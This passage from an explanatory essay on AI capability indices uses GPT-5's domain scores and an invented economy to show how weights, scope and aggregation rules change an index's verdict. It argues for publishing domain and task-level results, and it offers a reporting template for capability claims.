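GPT-5's index falls below one half only if several of its weak domains have high weights at the same time. This rarely happens by chance, which is why the 99% is consistent with a lowest index of 43.5%. But people choose weights for reasons, and someone who thinks that perception and memory are the foundation of intelligence would deliberately give high weights to four of GPT-5's five weakest domains.

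Random sampling also favors equal weights, and the effect grows with the number of components. When every set of weights is equally likely, the standard deviation of the index across draws is the standard deviation of the component scores divided by √(n + 1), where n is the number of components. For GPT-5's ten domains, that is 31.3/√11, or 9.4 points. With 100 components and the same spread of scores, it would be 3.1 points, so nearly every draw would be close to the equal-weight result. An evaluator could then report that 99% of weightings give the same verdict, mainly because the index has many components.

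So the share of draws that support the claim is not the probability that the claim is true. It would be closer to that probability if the draws reflected how often informed people choose each weighting, for instance because the evaluator had surveyed them. Without such evidence, the lowest and highest index are more informative than the share, and sampling is most useful when the choices are too complicated to work out those limits by hand.

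### Finding the choice that matters most

An index depends on other choices besides its weights. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend sensitivity analysis to check whether a composite indicator is robust. Foster and colleagues describe studies of this type that vary the weights, the scaling of the scores, the aggregation rule and the choice of components together, then examine the spread of results.

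Here are twelve versions of the index for the invented economy, combining three weightings, two scopes and two aggregation rules:

| Index (%) | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups, arithmetic mean | 44.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| All five groups, geometric mean | 33.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Without trades and transport, arithmetic mean | 55.3 | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| Without trades and transport, geometric mean | 50.7 | 54.4 | 52.4 |

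Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the spread of these results among the choices. For each choice, average the results for each option, then divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all twelve results. (Paruolo and colleagues used the same ratio to measure a component's influence.)

The average is 42.4% with trades and transport included and 55.0% without them. This choice of scope accounts for 65% of the total variance, the aggregation rule for 24%, and the weights for 8%. The remaining 3% comes from combinations of these choices. For example, leaving out trades and transport raises the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean.

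All six versions that leave out trades and transport pass a threshold of one half, but only one of the six that include the group does. People arguing about wages and labour shares in this economy would do better to settle first whether physical work counts. That might not end the argument, because the verdict still depends on the weights when all five groups are included and combined with the arithmetic mean.

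The shares depend on which options the evaluator includes. Adding task-count weights would increase the share due to weights, and dropping the geometric mean would remove the share due to the rule. An option that nobody could defend for the claim shouldn't be in the analysis. Seven of the twelve versions pass, but as with random weights, that doesn't make the claim 58% likely to be true.

### Why the total isn't enough

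None of these tests is possible if an evaluator publishes only a total, because recalculating the index with other weights requires the domain scores. A model that scored 57% in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5, but its index would stay at 57%, past halfway, under any weights. Someone who knows only the total can't tell the two models apart. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

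Reynolds shows that an average score can stay the same while scores on individual items change. If one test item improves by 0.2 and another gets worse by 0.2, the average doesn't change, although a user who cares mainly about the second item is worse off. In a real case Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point, but scores on individual items typically moved by almost seven points in one direction or the other. The comparisons share many questions and related models, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

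Domain scores can hide the same kind of movement, and they also fix the choice of domains. A hospital that wants to know how an AI would do on its own mix of work has to group and weight the results itself, because the developer doesn't know what that mix is. The hospital needs results for individual tasks to do this, so it can't if the developer has kept only averages.

Reynolds doesn't think everything has to be public, as long as somebody can check the claims people want to make. Test questions can be confidential, and publishing them may let developers train on the answers. Independent auditors could see the full results instead, or the evaluator could publish each task's score with a description of the task but not its text.

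Reynolds proposes a record with 13 fields for linking a test result to a later use, including an event that would reopen the question. A shorter version, adapted for a capability index, could look like this:

| What to report | Entry for the invented economy |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | AI can do most of the economically valuable work |
| Scope and date | All five groups, with pay and employment at the starting date |
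| System tested | One AI, including any tools it used, with the number of attempts per task |
| Scores | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, as shares of the work in each group, with margins of error and results for all 100 tasks |
| Untested work | None |
| Aggregation rule and threshold | Arithmetic mean, one half, both fixed before testing |
| Admissible weights | Wage shares (value measured by pay), labour shares (work measured by workers) and any mixture |
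| Rejected weights | Task counts (tasks chosen for ease of testing) and equal groups (arbitrary divisions) |
| Lowest and highest index | 44.0% with labour shares, 50.9% with wage shares |
| Where the verdict changes | When wage shares have seven eighths of the weight |
| Verdict | Undecided |
| When to repeat the test | After a new version of the AI or a large change in pay or employment |
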